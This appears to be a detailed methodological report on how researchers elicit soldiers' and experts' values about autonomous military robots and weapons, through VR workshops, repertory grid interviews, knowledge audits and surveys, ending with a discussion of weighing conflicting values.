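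Design teams should aim for calibrated trust, which means that soldiers rely on a robot as much as its actual reliability in the situation warrants. In the riverbed experiment, some participants learned at the end that the robot's shortcut had run into quicksand and the mission had failed. Those who had heard the robot's explanation still rated it about as trustworthy as other participants rated a silent robot whose shortcut had worked; the difference was not statistically significant. A good explanation can therefore protect trust in a robot that has just made a bad decision, so design teams should not simply try to increase soldiers' trust.

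Training was meant to teach people what the robot can do and to teach the robot about the people it works with. The soldiers thought that exercises could cover some of this, but that much of the learning would happen on the job and that briefings and debriefings would probably matter a lot. This is realistic, but a team may still be learning to work together while civilians depend on it. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) recommends showing people before a mission how a robot reaches its decisions, including the logic and data behind them, so that they don't begin with too much or too little trust. At least part of the learning would then happen before the mission starts.

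The study reports least about the soldiers' views on accountability, which they linked to the chain of command and to legal questions about operations with robots. Suppose the robot misses a child under a blanket because its camera is too low, and a soldier relies on its report and moves on. The chain of command shows who gave the orders, but not how to divide the blame among that soldier, the commander who sent the robot in and the people who approved the camera.

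### What the simulation adds

The argument for immersion is that people notice some things only while doing a job. A soldier who agrees in a meeting room that a robot can work out of sight may find this intolerable when standing in a virtual street with no idea which room the robot is in. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that participants have to be immersed enough to appreciate the tensions between values. They suggest that a guided walkthrough or writing the scenario together could work instead of virtual reality.

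*Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026) used a similar method to study household robots with abilities that no robot yet has. People played the robots in virtual reality. The paper argues that immersion helps participants settle into a role quickly and suggests this could improve the role-play.

What participants do in the simulation probably matters more than how real it looks. A soldier who only watches a robot go through a door doesn't have to decide anything based on what it finds. *A Decade of Human-Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses* (2026), a review of virtual and augmented reality in research on social robots, found that nearly half of the studies allowed no interaction with the robot, and most of the others allowed only short scripted commands.

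A virtual robot also lacks a real one's practical faults, such as a flat battery, unless someone programs them in. Van der Maarel, Verweij and colleagues studied the Dutch army's robotics unit, where soldiers try out real prototypes that often don't fully work. According to Utrecht University's *That really appeals to me*, many of the difficulties there were practical, and the soldiers became disillusioned. One commander said of the platoon that the men "are not an experiment to me". Some soldiers saw remote, screen-based work replacing action and wondered whether this was what they had joined for. None of the five values quite covers that worry, which evidently emerged over months of working with real robots and is unlikely to come up in an hour with a virtual one.

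People may also behave differently around a simulated machine, for example in how close they let it come. Researchers have compared virtual and real robots on such points for years, and *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) extends the comparison to teamwork. Simulator results alone are therefore probably a poor basis for setting a robot's minimum distance from a soldier.

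### How much the study can support

The TNO study shows that a short simulation and a workshop can produce specific complaints that a designer can act on. Most writing on meaningful human control offers nothing comparable. The study is much weaker evidence of what soldiers in general value, because the group was so small and the results are reported as "one participant" or "many", without counts. The soldiers discussed priorities but did not formally rank the values, so the map gives no basis for putting trust above accountability. They might also have discussed accountability far more if the robot had been armed.

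The study also can't show that the simulation made a difference, because there was no comparison group. Everyone did the simulation in virtual reality, then had a week to think, then talked in a group. Any of the three could have produced the insights. A fairer test would give some groups the simulation and others the same scenario on paper, with the same facilitator for all. It would need several groups of each kind, because members of a group influence each other's answers.

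The researchers wrote requirements for a second design cycle but did not report carrying one out, so the study does not show whether a robot that announced its location would have made these soldiers feel more in control or only annoyed them.

No published study appears to have repeated the exercise with other soldiers or with an armed robot. *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, by van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025), used individual interviews with twelve experts instead. A repeat would most likely come from the ELSA Lab Defence, a Dutch research consortium on the ethical, legal and societal aspects of military AI, which Leiden University lists as running from 2022 to 2027. Its plans, according to Mondai's *ELSA-lab DEFENCE*, include case studies of semi-autonomous robots and research on how defence personnel's views of military AI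 change over time.

### Running a session

A team that wants to use the method could proceed as follows:

1. Build the simulation around decisions. The robot should leave the soldier's sight, lose its connection and make at least one mistake, and the soldier should have to do something about each.
2. Let participants practise with the equipment first, so that they aren't still learning to use the treadmill when the first casualty appears.
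3. Interview each person straight after the simulation. Ask what they wanted to know and couldn't find out, and when they would have liked to intervene. They may forget these details within a week, or adopt a colleague's version.
4. Hold the workshop a few days later. Walk through the same mission, stop at each decision, and have everyone write down what matters before anyone speaks.
5. For every value someone names, ask whose it is and what would violate it. "Whose knowledge?" takes a few seconds to ask and would prevent the most likely misreading of the Dutch results.
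6. Ask what each person would give up for that value, and record disagreements without forcing a vote.
7. Draw the map, keep the concrete remarks attached to it, and return it to the participants for correction.

Some problems are visible during the session. If participants talk mostly about the graphics or feel sick, the simulation is interfering with the exercise, and a walkthrough on paper would work better. If they praise the robot and can't name a situation in which they would switch it off, the robot has probably worked too well, and the facilitator should run the mission again with a failure in it. If a group that contains both a medic and an intelligence specialist agrees on every tension, people may be following the most senior person present. The team should also compare the final map with the list of moral risks it wrote beforehand. If the two are nearly identical, the soldiers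 may have done little more than confirm what the researchers already thought.

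## Interviewing people one at a time

Interviewing people separately prevents colleagues and superiors from influencing their answers, as can happen in a workshop. But interviewees don't have to respond to each other's objections, and an analyst has to decide afterwards which of them meant the same thing.

### How a repertory grid works

The psychologist George Kelly introduced the repertory grid in 1955 as part of a theory of personality. Interviewers use it to find out which distinctions a person draws among a set of examples, in that person's own words. Kelly called each distinction a construct and its two opposite ends poles. The interviewer asks for both poles because a word can be unclear without its opposite. If one person contrasts "controlled" with "autonomous" and another contrasts it with "reckless", they mean different things by "controlled".

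The interview has five steps:

1. The interviewer presents a set of examples, such as eight military systems.
2. The interviewer picks three of them and asks which two are alike and how the third differs.
3. The participant names the contrast and both of its poles.
4. They repeat this with other sets of three until the participant has no new contrasts to offer. Seven to ten sets are usually enough.
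5. The participant rates every example on every construct, from 1 (one pole) to 5 (the other).

Participants can practise using animals as examples. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, a participant might say that the cat and the dog are suitable as pets and the elephant isn't. The participant then rates each animal on a scale from "suitable as a pet" to "not suitable as a pet".

The grid below is an excerpt from one that van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) collected from an expert on human control. The Reaper is an armed drone that two people fly remotely. The anti-radar munition is the loitering munition from the desert example. The face-seeking drone is a hypothetical weapon that searches for a person whose photograph the operator has uploaded. The computer virus, modelled on Stuxnet, spreads widely but attacks only one kind of machine, and nobody can recall it. The expert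 supplied the first four constructs, and the researchers added the last one to every grid.

| Construct | 1 means | 5 means | Reaper | Anti-radar munition | Face-seeking drone | Computer virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control moment | Continuous | Prior | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Domain of operation | Physical | Virtual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Task load | High | Low | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Moral sensitivity | High | Low | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
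| Moral permissibility | High | Low | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The anti-radar munition and the face-seeking drone have the same ratings in the first three rows, but this expert rated the munition fairly permissible and the drone as impermissible as the scale allows. The timing of control can't explain that difference. The Reaper, which people control throughout its flight, got the same permissibility rating as a munition they can't call back. This expert therefore didn't object to fire-and-forget weapons as such, though a designer might have assumed otherwise. The anti-radar munition and the drone do differ in moral sensitivity, probably because the drone targets people.

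Control moment and task load seem to be different ideas, even though their ratings here are identical. Elsewhere in the grid, a robot that takes typed instructions scored 3 on control moment and 1 on task load. An interviewer who notices matching ratings can ask about them immediately, which isn't possible with a questionnaire.

### Twelve experts and eight systems

Between March and May 2024, the researchers held two-hour interviews with twelve experts in Australia and the Netherlands, about half of them by video call. Four worked in human factors (the study of how people use machines), four in engineering and artificial intelligence, three in philosophy and one in the military. The eight systems ranged from an ordinary car to a robot teammate like the one in *Terminator*. One was a program that spreads false stories on social media and learns which messages persuade people. The experts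 produced 156 constructs in total, giving 1,248 ratings across the eight systems.

On average, the experts judged the propaganda program the most immoral system, closely followed by the face-seeking drone, but individual ratings varied widely. Some thought the drone was wrong because face recognition is unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the anti-radar munition. Before judging a system, several wanted to know how it had been tested. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn against calculating which constructs go with a judgment of "morally wrong", since eight systems are too few for reliable correlations.

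To compare the experts, the researchers grouped constructs with similar meanings under shared names. One researcher proposed groups, another refined them, and they continued until they agreed. This produced 17 common constructs, which covered 111 of the original 156. Another 26 each came from only one expert. The researchers set aside the remaining 19 because their meaning was unclear and the expert had probably found a better term elsewhere in the interview.

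They then measured how far the experts' vocabularies overlapped using the Jaccard index, which is the number of constructs two people share divided by the number of different constructs they used between them. Suppose Anna names autonomy, trust, timing of control and lethality, and Ben names autonomy, trust, training and destructiveness. They share two of six constructs, so their index is 0.33. The index ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

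No construct appeared in all twelve interviews, so an index for the whole group would be 0. The researchers therefore averaged the index across all 66 possible pairs of experts and got 0.1755, about what two people would score if each named ten constructs and they had three in common. The overlap seems small, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately picked people from different fields. Nobody seems to have used this measure on a repertory grid before, so there is no normal value to compare it with.

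Using the same word doesn't guarantee agreement either. For each common construct, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each system (how far ratings spread around their average), then averaged it over the eight systems. Lethality had the lowest average, at 0.5. Team membership had the highest, at 2.1, followed by trust, training and moral sensitivity at 1.4 each.

Trust and training are also two of the five values the Dutch soldiers named in their workshop. If experts can't agree on which of eight systems are easy to trust, a designer shouldn't assume that everyone who asks for "trust" wants the same thing. However, the trust figure comes from seven constructs, and the training and team membership figures come from only three each. With three ratings on a five-point scale, the team membership figure could not have exceeded about 2.3, so for almost every system,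 one person's rating was near one end of the scale and another's was near the other. That could be real disagreement about what a team is, but one reversed scale would produce the same pattern. The researchers corrected the reversed scales they found, but outsiders can't check this one because the full grids are private to protect the participants.

None of the 17 common constructs concerns accountability, although the soldiers did raise it. This may be a limitation of the method. The interviewer asks how one system differs from two others, so an expert who thinks accountability matters equally for all eight systems has little reason to mention it. The choice of systems also affects the answers. The distinction between physical and virtual systems came up eleven times, probably because two of the eight were software. A team that uses a grid to find values should add a direct question at the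 end, such as "What should be true of all of these?"

The study is good evidence that specialists mean different things when they talk to one another about human control. It provides little evidence about operators, since only one of the twelve experts came from the military. A grid for soldiers would work best with equipment they have used, plus one or two future machines, so that they could base most of their ratings on experience.

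### The design map

The researchers next sorted the common constructs into three kinds of requirement, as a rough guide for engineers. A functional requirement comes from the problem or from the goals of the people involved. A design requirement comes from an engineer's choice about how to meet those goals. A derived requirement follows from such choices and often becomes clear only as the design develops. For the house-search robot, staying undetected might be a functional requirement, letting it choose its own route a design requirement, and a longer briefing for the soldiers a derived requirement.

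Van Diggelen and colleagues write that they sorted all the common constructs, but their table lists 17 and they count only 15 requirements (six functional, six design and three derived). They don't explain the difference. The design map also includes "visibility", which isn't in the table under that name. These discrepancies don't undermine the interviews, but a team that wants to reuse the map should rebuild it from the table.

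The map has a layer for each kind of requirement, and lines show which requirements depend on others. One line runs from visibility to autonomy, because on a covert mission the machine has to limit its radio signals and so must do more without instructions. Another runs from autonomy to the operator's situation awareness, meaning how well the operator knows what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The researchers reason that a highly autonomous machine doesn't need the operator's involvement in real time, so the operator needs less awareness.

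That is true of steering the machine, but it is a doubtful guide to meaningful human control. A commander doesn't have to steer a loitering munition in the desert, but does need to know whether herders have camped beside the radar. It would be safer to read the line as a warning that autonomy and radio silence make awareness harder to get, so people need more of it before launch.

The eight systems differed widely on the six design requirements, which the researchers take as a sign that engineers have a lot of freedom. They concede that the systems differed partly because they had asked for differences. The map is still useful as a list of choices that someone will have to make, but it doesn't help an engineer decide how much autonomy is too much.

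### Asking operators about their work

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out which decisions people make at work and what they notice, know and aim for when making them. In the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018) describe a version for people who will work with autonomous machines, called the human-machine teaming knowledge audit. They developed it at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, around ten themes from earlier research. Several of these themes directly concern control. For example, "directability" means that people can stop the machine, change its course or take over. The guide's reason for including this is that people are ultimately accountable for how the system performs.

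The guide allows 90 minutes for each interview. In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the future machine and asks about the person's job, its hardest parts and the automation already in use. The remaining hour covers the themes and at least one real incident. The interviewer keeps asking for examples because experts tend to speak vaguely to avoid boring people with details. MITRE staff later adapted the audit for online interviews with six specialists in wargaming military plans, according to a MITRE presentation (2020).

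*Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024), a US Space Force study, is a fuller example. It concerned MACHINA, software that schedules a worldwide network of telescopes for tracking satellites and debris. An operator gives MACHINA an objective, such as tracking one satellite, and it works out where and when to point each telescope. The researchers report interviewing eight people, although their table of participants lists seven. Participants had between nine months and forty years of experience. Three were testing MACHINA as part of its development, so they were not neutral judges. Each session lasted an hour, and one was a group interview with four operators.

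Interviewers asked about the mission and its difficulties, explained MACHINA, asked about an occasion when the operator had to improvise, and then moved on to the audit questions. To explore predictability, they asked operators whether their job included anticipating what might happen next, what historical information they needed for that, how much missions varied, and whether they ever set automated alerts. None of these questions mentioned trust or any other value.

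The researchers then mapped the answers to causes of trust in three steps. At least two of them read the notes from each interview and picked out "cognitive requirements", meaning things that the people and the software together have to be able to do. They linked each requirement to one or more of the audit's themes. All three then separately assigned the requirements to causes of trust and met to settle their differences, ending up with 22 requirements. Three of the causes come from a well-known 1995 account of trust between people, and the researchers added the fourth:

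| Cause of trust | What it means for software | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can it do what I need? | Detect a real satellite manoeuvre in noisy data |
| Benevolence | Does it share my picture of the situation and help me think? | Let operators at one site see what another has scheduled |
| Integrity | Does it behave as I expect? | Show the reasons behind a schedule |
| Task assignment | Am I willing to hand this task over? | Leave priorities to people |

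The last row matters most for meaningful human control. One operator said, "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself". Fitzgerald and colleagues explain that people may know about political events or a change in the commander's intentions that the software can't take into account. Another operator wanted a person to approve each schedule before it ran. When asked about everyday work, operators had named a decision they would not give up and given a practical reason for keeping it.

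The link to trust is weaker. In the 1995 account, benevolence meant wanting to do good to the person who trusts you. Scheduling software has no such wishes, so the researchers redefined the word as shared awareness of the situation, which readers of the results could misunderstand. They also did not measure whether any of the proposed features changed how much operators trusted MACHINA. Their 22 requirements for the screen and the software are well-informed suggestions that still need testing.

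### Pilots and their machine teammates

An audit is less useful when there is no particular machine to discuss. In *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming* (*AI and Ethics*, 2023), Lopez, Textor and colleagues held 14 semi-structured interviews with US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates, trust and ethics. Semi-structured means that the interviewer has a list of topics but follows up on whatever the person says. The researchers then looked for recurring themes across the interviews.

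The main theme was that the pilots saw themselves as parents of a developing machine. They would feel responsible for what it did, and they might still trust it after an unethical act early on. Once they thought the machine had matured, a similar act would probably make them lose trust in it. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted they could. They would also expect it to show that it was improving or planned to improve.

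This idea of accountability is more specific than the one the soldiers' workshop produced, but it could be unfair to pilots. Parents have years to shape a child's behaviour, whereas a pilot may receive software that a company trained and can change overnight. A pilot who feels responsible but can't influence the machine could end up in the moral crumple zone, taking the blame for others' decisions. Someone also has to judge when the machine has matured, and a software update could invalidate that judgment.

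Interviews like these collect predictions about how people would react, and the predictions may be wrong. In a related study, *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, participants did a team task with a simulated machine teammate that committed ethical violations. They said afterwards that they trusted it less, although they still thought it could do its tasks. Apologies and denials from the machine did not restore their trust. The pilots wanted an explanation and signs of improvement, which are different from an apology or a denial, so this result doesn't refute them. But it is a reason not to build a system on the assumption that operators will forgive a new machine for an unethical act.

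### Which interview to use

The repertory grid suits the early stage of a project, when specialists from several fields use the same words differently or the team doesn't yet know which distinctions matter. It needs a varied set of systems and participants willing to spend an hour comparing and rating them. The twelve experts generally found it engaging, but soldiers with a full training schedule might not. The knowledge audit works better once the team has a prototype or a clear plan, because operators can then say what they would need to see and when they would want to step in. An open interview suits broad questions about responsibility, especially ones the team hasn't thought of.

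Twelve two-hour grid interviews take 24 hours, and the researchers found the sorting afterwards time-consuming, as no existing software supported it. For the audit, McDermott and colleagues recommend interviewing at least three to five people in each role. A system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager would need at least nine 90-minute interviews, or 13.5 hours. With three researchers in each interview, as in the Space Force study, that is about 40 hours of staff time, excluding analysis.

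The guide advises thinking twice before recording interviews, because transcription takes so long, and recommends a good note-taker instead. That is sensible for questions about screens and schedules but riskier for questions about values, because a note-taker who writes "wants more knowledge" may not record whose knowledge the person meant. Where security rules forbid recording, as they did at one Space Force site, the interviewer can read the key sentences from the notes back to the person and ask for corrections.

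### How grouping can distort the answers

All three methods depend on an analyst to decide which answers belong together, and that decision can change the result. Anna and Ben had an index of 0.33 when lethality and destructiveness counted as separate constructs. If an analyst merges the two, Anna and Ben share three constructs out of five, and their index rises to 0.6 even though their answers are the same. The researchers in the grid study kept these two constructs separate, and they also separated "autonomy" from "human involvement", which other analysts might have combined. The average of 0.1755 therefore partly reflects how finely they sorted the answers.

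Grouping constructs can also hide a difference in meaning. The expert whose grid appears above had another construct called "situational awareness", on which the car and the Reaper got the lowest possible score and the face-seeking drone got the highest. These scores make sense if the expert meant the machine's own awareness. They would be strange for the operator's awareness, because a driver has to watch the road and the drone's operator can't watch anything after launch. But the common construct with almost the same name is about how much awareness the human requires. If this row went into that group, the group's average mixes the two meanings.

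In open interviews, the name an analyst gives a theme can influence the design. A different analyst might have read the pilots' interviews and chosen "instructor" instead of "parent". Like a parent, an instructor feels responsible for a learner and forgives early mistakes. But "parent" mainly suggests patience, while "instructor" suggests set tests, a formal sign-off and a second set of controls, which an engineer could build.

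A team can reduce these distortions fairly cheaply:

- Two analysts should group the answers separately before they compare results, and report how often they disagreed.
- They should keep each person's original words and both poles next to the group name, so that a designer can see what "trust" replaced.
- They should recalculate any index with a coarser and a finer grouping, and not rely on a conclusion that holds under only one of them.
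- They should send the groups back to the people they interviewed and ask whether anything is in the wrong place.

The last check will probably catch the most errors, because only the expert knows whose situational awareness that row described.

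## Surveying military personnel

A workshop can show that some soldiers want a robot to use its own judgement, but not how many soldiers in the army agree. If four out of eight randomly chosen soldiers hold a view, the true share in the army could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. If 400 out of 800 hold it, the range narrows to about 47% to 53%. A survey can also show which features of a machine affect people's opinions of it, provided that researchers randomly vary how they describe the machine.

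Those ranges assume a random sample, which none of the surveys below had. The surveys' percentages therefore describe the people who answered more reliably than they describe a whole army.

### The same attack by two kinds of drone

Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed 239 people at the Dutch defence ministry, 149 military and 90 civilian. Each respondent read a story much like Verdiesen's convoy example, in which an armed drone destroys a fast car driven by a known insurgent. In this version, the attack also kills five children playing nearby.

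In one version, a person operates the drone, and in another, the drone is autonomous. In a third, the autonomous drone also weighs its options before attacking. Everything else is the same, including the deaths, so differences in the answers should reflect what respondents thought about who or what was in control.

Respondents rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). They considered the attack about equally harmful, fair and in line with their expectations in every version, but they had more confidence in the human-operated drone and supported its use more. The average ratings for the other four statements were:

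| Statement | Human-operated drone | The two autonomous versions |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 28 and 24 |
| It can be trusted to act correctly in future | 41 | 30 and 30 |
| Its actions worry me | 53 | 67 and 72 |
| It is to blame for the action | 23 | 15 and 18 |

The researchers asked 294 civilians the same questions through an online job platform. The civilians also worried more about the autonomous drone, but they trusted both kinds of drone about equally and saw little difference in respect for dignity. Unlike the defence staff, they blamed the autonomous drone more. Verdiesen and colleagues caution against comparing the two groups directly, because neither is representative.

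The blame result is the hardest to use because the statement, "The drone is to blame for the action", leaves out the pilot, the commander and the manufacturer. A respondent who blamed the pilot might have agreed because they counted the pilot and drone together, or disagreed because they thought a drone can't be guilty of anything. A team that cares about accountability should ask about each person separately.

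The sample also has problems. About 40 military personnel passed the survey on to colleagues, and 227 of the 239 respondents were men. The group that read the basic autonomous version had 32 more people than the group that read about the human-operated drone. Verdiesen (2020), in *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, suggests that people expecting a survey about autonomous weapons may have quit when they got a story about an ordinary drone. If so, the groups may have differed before anyone answered a question. Faulty software could also explain the difference in group size.

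The thesis also reports that defence staff attributed more agency, such as thought and free will, to the basic autonomous drone than to the human-operated one. Verdiesen had expected soldiers to see the autonomous drone as just another weapon. The two stories differed only in the term used for the drone, so the word "autonomous" alone apparently changed how people imagined it.

### Australian cadets and four levels of autonomy

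In 2019, researchers asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy whether they would deploy on a combat mission in a team with robots. Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report the answers for four levels of autonomy. When a person controlled every function, 3.3% were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. This rose to 6% when the robot could perform some preprogrammed functions by itself. When the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in a set area, 51.7% were still at least somewhat willing.

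Among the future officers Galliott and Wyatt surveyed, 41.9% in the Navy, 48.2% in the Army and 50% in the Air Force were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous robot. Weighted by group size, these figures suggest an overall share of about 47%. That is a large share, but a ministry shouldn't quote it as a majority, even though Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy with such a robot.

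The cadets also rated the importance of various benefits and risks. Between 83% and 89% said it was important that autonomous systems could reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians, while fewer than 12% said the same about harm to enemy combatants. A design team that relied on these ratings alone might not consider whether the machine can recognise a surrender.

Of the cadets surveyed, 86% rated inaccurate targeting an important risk, 83% safety, 75.5% loss of human control and 59.4% accountability. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that cadets feared a machine going rogue more than questions of accountability, which officers have to deal with anyway. That is plausible, but cadets may also have assumed that the chain of command had already settled who answers for a machine. The survey results fit both explanations, which lead to different designs.

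Respondents can also rate values as important without making trade-offs between them. A cadet can call accuracy, safety and human control all important without saying how much slower they would let the robot become to achieve them.

Nearly all the cadets were between 18 and 24, and probably few had any operational experience. Galliott and Wyatt doubt that the cadets who rejected even closely controlled robots would refuse to serve in a unit with remote gun turrets or the Phalanx, a ship's gun that finds its targets automatically. These cadets may have been reacting more to the word "robot" than to what the machine did.

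### Varying nine features at once

Real equipment combines many features. If officers distrust an autonomous weapon that is also inaccurate, a survey about that weapon can't show which feature bothers them. A conjoint experiment separates the effects of the features by asking about many hypothetical machines, with each feature chosen at random.

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) used this method with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers imagined a large war against a peer adversary in which the Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of the technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1. The versions varied in platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation and which other country had adopted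 the technology.

The effect of autonomy is the average rating of the fully autonomous versions (0.59) minus the average rating of the versions in which people and machine share control (0.68), or −0.09. The computer chose the other features at random, so both groups should have about the same mix of precise and imprecise machines, and of deadly and harmless ones. The effects of those features roughly cancel out in the subtraction, leaving the effect of autonomy.

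The main results were:

| Change in the description | Change in average trust |
|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

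Lushenko describes these as changes in the probability of trust, but they are changes in the average trust rating. On the original five-point scale, full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a point, and the highest number of civilian deaths lowered it by about one and a quarter points. Trust did not clearly differ by whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or by whether an adversary had also adopted it.

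Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation, so designers shouldn't assume that handing every function back to a person will increase trust.

An average effect can hide disagreement. If half the officers trusted ground robots more and the other half trusted them less, the average could be zero. Choosing the machines' features at random also produces some odd machines, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. The officers also knew how many people each machine would kill or save, which no commander knows beforehand. The large effect of civilian deaths shows that these officers cared about them, but officers might react differently to an uncertain warning on a screen.

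Lushenko's experiment asked officers to judge equipment that an army uses in a war. An earlier account of the experiment, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), describes it as a study of trust on the battlefield. That description fits the questions better than the one in the later paper, which refers to the war room in its title and presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions. The earlier account gives the sample as nearly 100 officers, who were not representative of the US military.

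Lushenko then repeated the survey with nearly 500 cadets in university officer training. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a machine that misidentified targets if it contributed a lot to the mission. A procurement office that surveyed only war college students would miss this difference. The cadets' responses might be a reason to train new officers on what happens to people who are misidentified.

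### Soldiers who have used the equipment

The most relevant recent surveys come from a US Army laboratory that questioned soldiers during and after exercises. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports four questionnaires conducted between December 2023 and September 2024, partly online and partly after exercises in which units fought one another. The number of respondents ranged from 140 for a questionnaire on battlefield robots to 10 for a pilot on rules of engagement.

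Opinions on lethal autonomous weapons ranged from never using them to letting AI identify and attack targets. The soldiers were generally more comfortable with surveillance and target detection. They didn't regard the machines as teammates. Many of their worries were about batteries, weather, network connections and breakdowns. Some expected to have to stay close to the machine and watch it carefully, which would offset part of the reduction in workload they hoped for.

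To have control over the machine, the personnel surveyed wanted it to distinguish targets from non-targets, show its own status and explain how it reached a result. They wanted commanders and operators to be able to stop it at any stage of an attack. Before deciding to use it, they wanted to know its success and failure rates in similar missions, preferably from people who had used it in bad conditions.

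The numerical answers are less useful. In free-text replies, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly forces and civilians. In another questionnaire, on how confident the AI should be before a soldier acted, the average answer was 70% to 80%. If a machine's stated confidence matches its accuracy, 20 out of every 100 targets it labels hostile with 80% confidence are not hostile. The soldiers may have taken "acting" to mean looking more closely, since the questions covered several stages of an attack. Only 22 people answered that questionnaire, and Mezzacappa and colleagues advise caution about the thresholds.

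They also recommend asking soldiers about specific functions of a specific system after they have used it, or at least seen it demonstrated. In their companion study, *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gathered data from 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop wargame to live firing. Eleven members of one platoon trained with a lethal drone and used it with simulated munitions. They filled in trust questionnaires before and after training, and after missions at platoon and company level.

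At the live-fire event, the exercise ended when all three drones had broken. An armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six operators completed a round of practice. The Dutch army's robotics unit had similar trouble with its prototypes.

The paper describes how the researchers collected the data but doesn't yet report whether trust rose or fell. The researchers used factor analysis to find questions whose answers varied together, which sorted the questions into four groups. Three groups were about whether the machine worked and followed the plan, whether it was dangerous, and how it compared with a soldier, while the fourth made little sense. The researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions asked two things at once.

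### What people say and what they do

Trust is hard to reduce to one number, even with a well-written questionnaire, because it depends on the task. Lushenko recounts a 2017 study by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, which found that the troops who direct air strikes preferred aircraft with pilots on board when ground forces were under fire, though drone operators disputed the findings. Similarly, a soldier might trust the house-search robot to find its way back but not to declare a bedroom empty, and averaging the two ratings would hide that difference.

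Rank matters for a similar reason. War college students may one day decide where to deploy robots, so their views on regulation and acceptable risk are relevant, but those views are a poor guide to practical questions such as how many messages a corporal can read while running. The Dutch averages have the same weakness, since more than a third of respondents were civilian employees.

People's stated trust in AI may also fail to predict what they do. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) found in *What is Human in Judgment?* that general beliefs about AI didn't predict whether West Point cadets and civilians followed its wrong advice in an aircraft-identification task. Someone can distrust AI in principle and still accept its answer with seven seconds to decide. Small changes in presentation also affect decisions. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*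 that Israeli personnel were less willing to approve strikes recommended by software than by human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed the gap.

### Which answers a designer can use

Survey answers are most useful for design when they name a function and come from people who have used something similar. By that standard, few of these findings can inform a requirement directly:

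| Finding | Use in design |
|---|---|
| US soldiers want to be able to stop the machine at any stage | Can inform a requirement, though engineers still have to set the response time |
| US soldiers want its record in similar missions | Can inform the contents of a briefing |
| Senior US officers trust shared control more than full autonomy or manual operation | Supports keeping people involved, but leaves open which decisions they should make |
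| Dutch defence staff see less respect for dignity in an autonomous attack | Shows that a requirement is needed, but not what it should say |
| 59.4% of Australian cadets call accountability important | Shows that a requirement is needed, but not who should answer for what |
| US soldiers want 70% to 80% confidence before acting | Shows that a threshold is needed, but is too uncertain to supply the number |

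A team can get better answers by comparing two versions of its own machine. For the house-search robot, some soldiers could use a version that waits at a bedroom door until someone answers, while others use a version that goes in after 30 seconds. After the exercise, both groups would rate how much they trusted the robot's report and say whether they had felt able to stop the robot.

Finding enough soldiers would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference between the groups (0.4 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance threshold), the team would need about 100 people in each group. The largest of the six Army events had 26. If every soldier used both versions, about 50 might be enough, assuming that each person's two ratings are moderately correlated. Half should start with each version, because a soldier who has just watched the robot walk in on a sleeping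 family may judge the second version differently.

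## Ranking values and settling conflicts between them

Suppose a team runs that comparison. The soldiers feel more able to stop the robot that waits at the bedroom door, but they find casualties sooner with the one that goes in after 30 seconds. A longer wait protects privacy but takes more time, and an engineer can't work out how long the robot should wait from a list of values alone. The soldiers in the Dutch workshop discussed tensions of this kind but did not rank the values. Somebody has to decide which value takes priority, by how much and in which situations, and if nobody else does, the programmer who sets the timer will decide by default.

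### Limits that nobody may trade

Legal duties, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, should stay out of the ranking. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) sets three separate requirements for the use of AI: it must be lawful, follow five values-based principles such as accountability and explainability, and have controls in proportion to its risks. Because lawfulness is separate from the principles, a project can't make up for an unlawful weapon by making it easy to explain.

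This matters because the most common way of combining values, a weighted score, lets a strength in one place pay for a weakness in another. In the invented example below, a team scores two weapons from 0 to 10 and multiplies each score by a weight:

| | Telling civilians from combatants (weight 0.5) | Speed (0.3) | Low cost (0.2) | Total |
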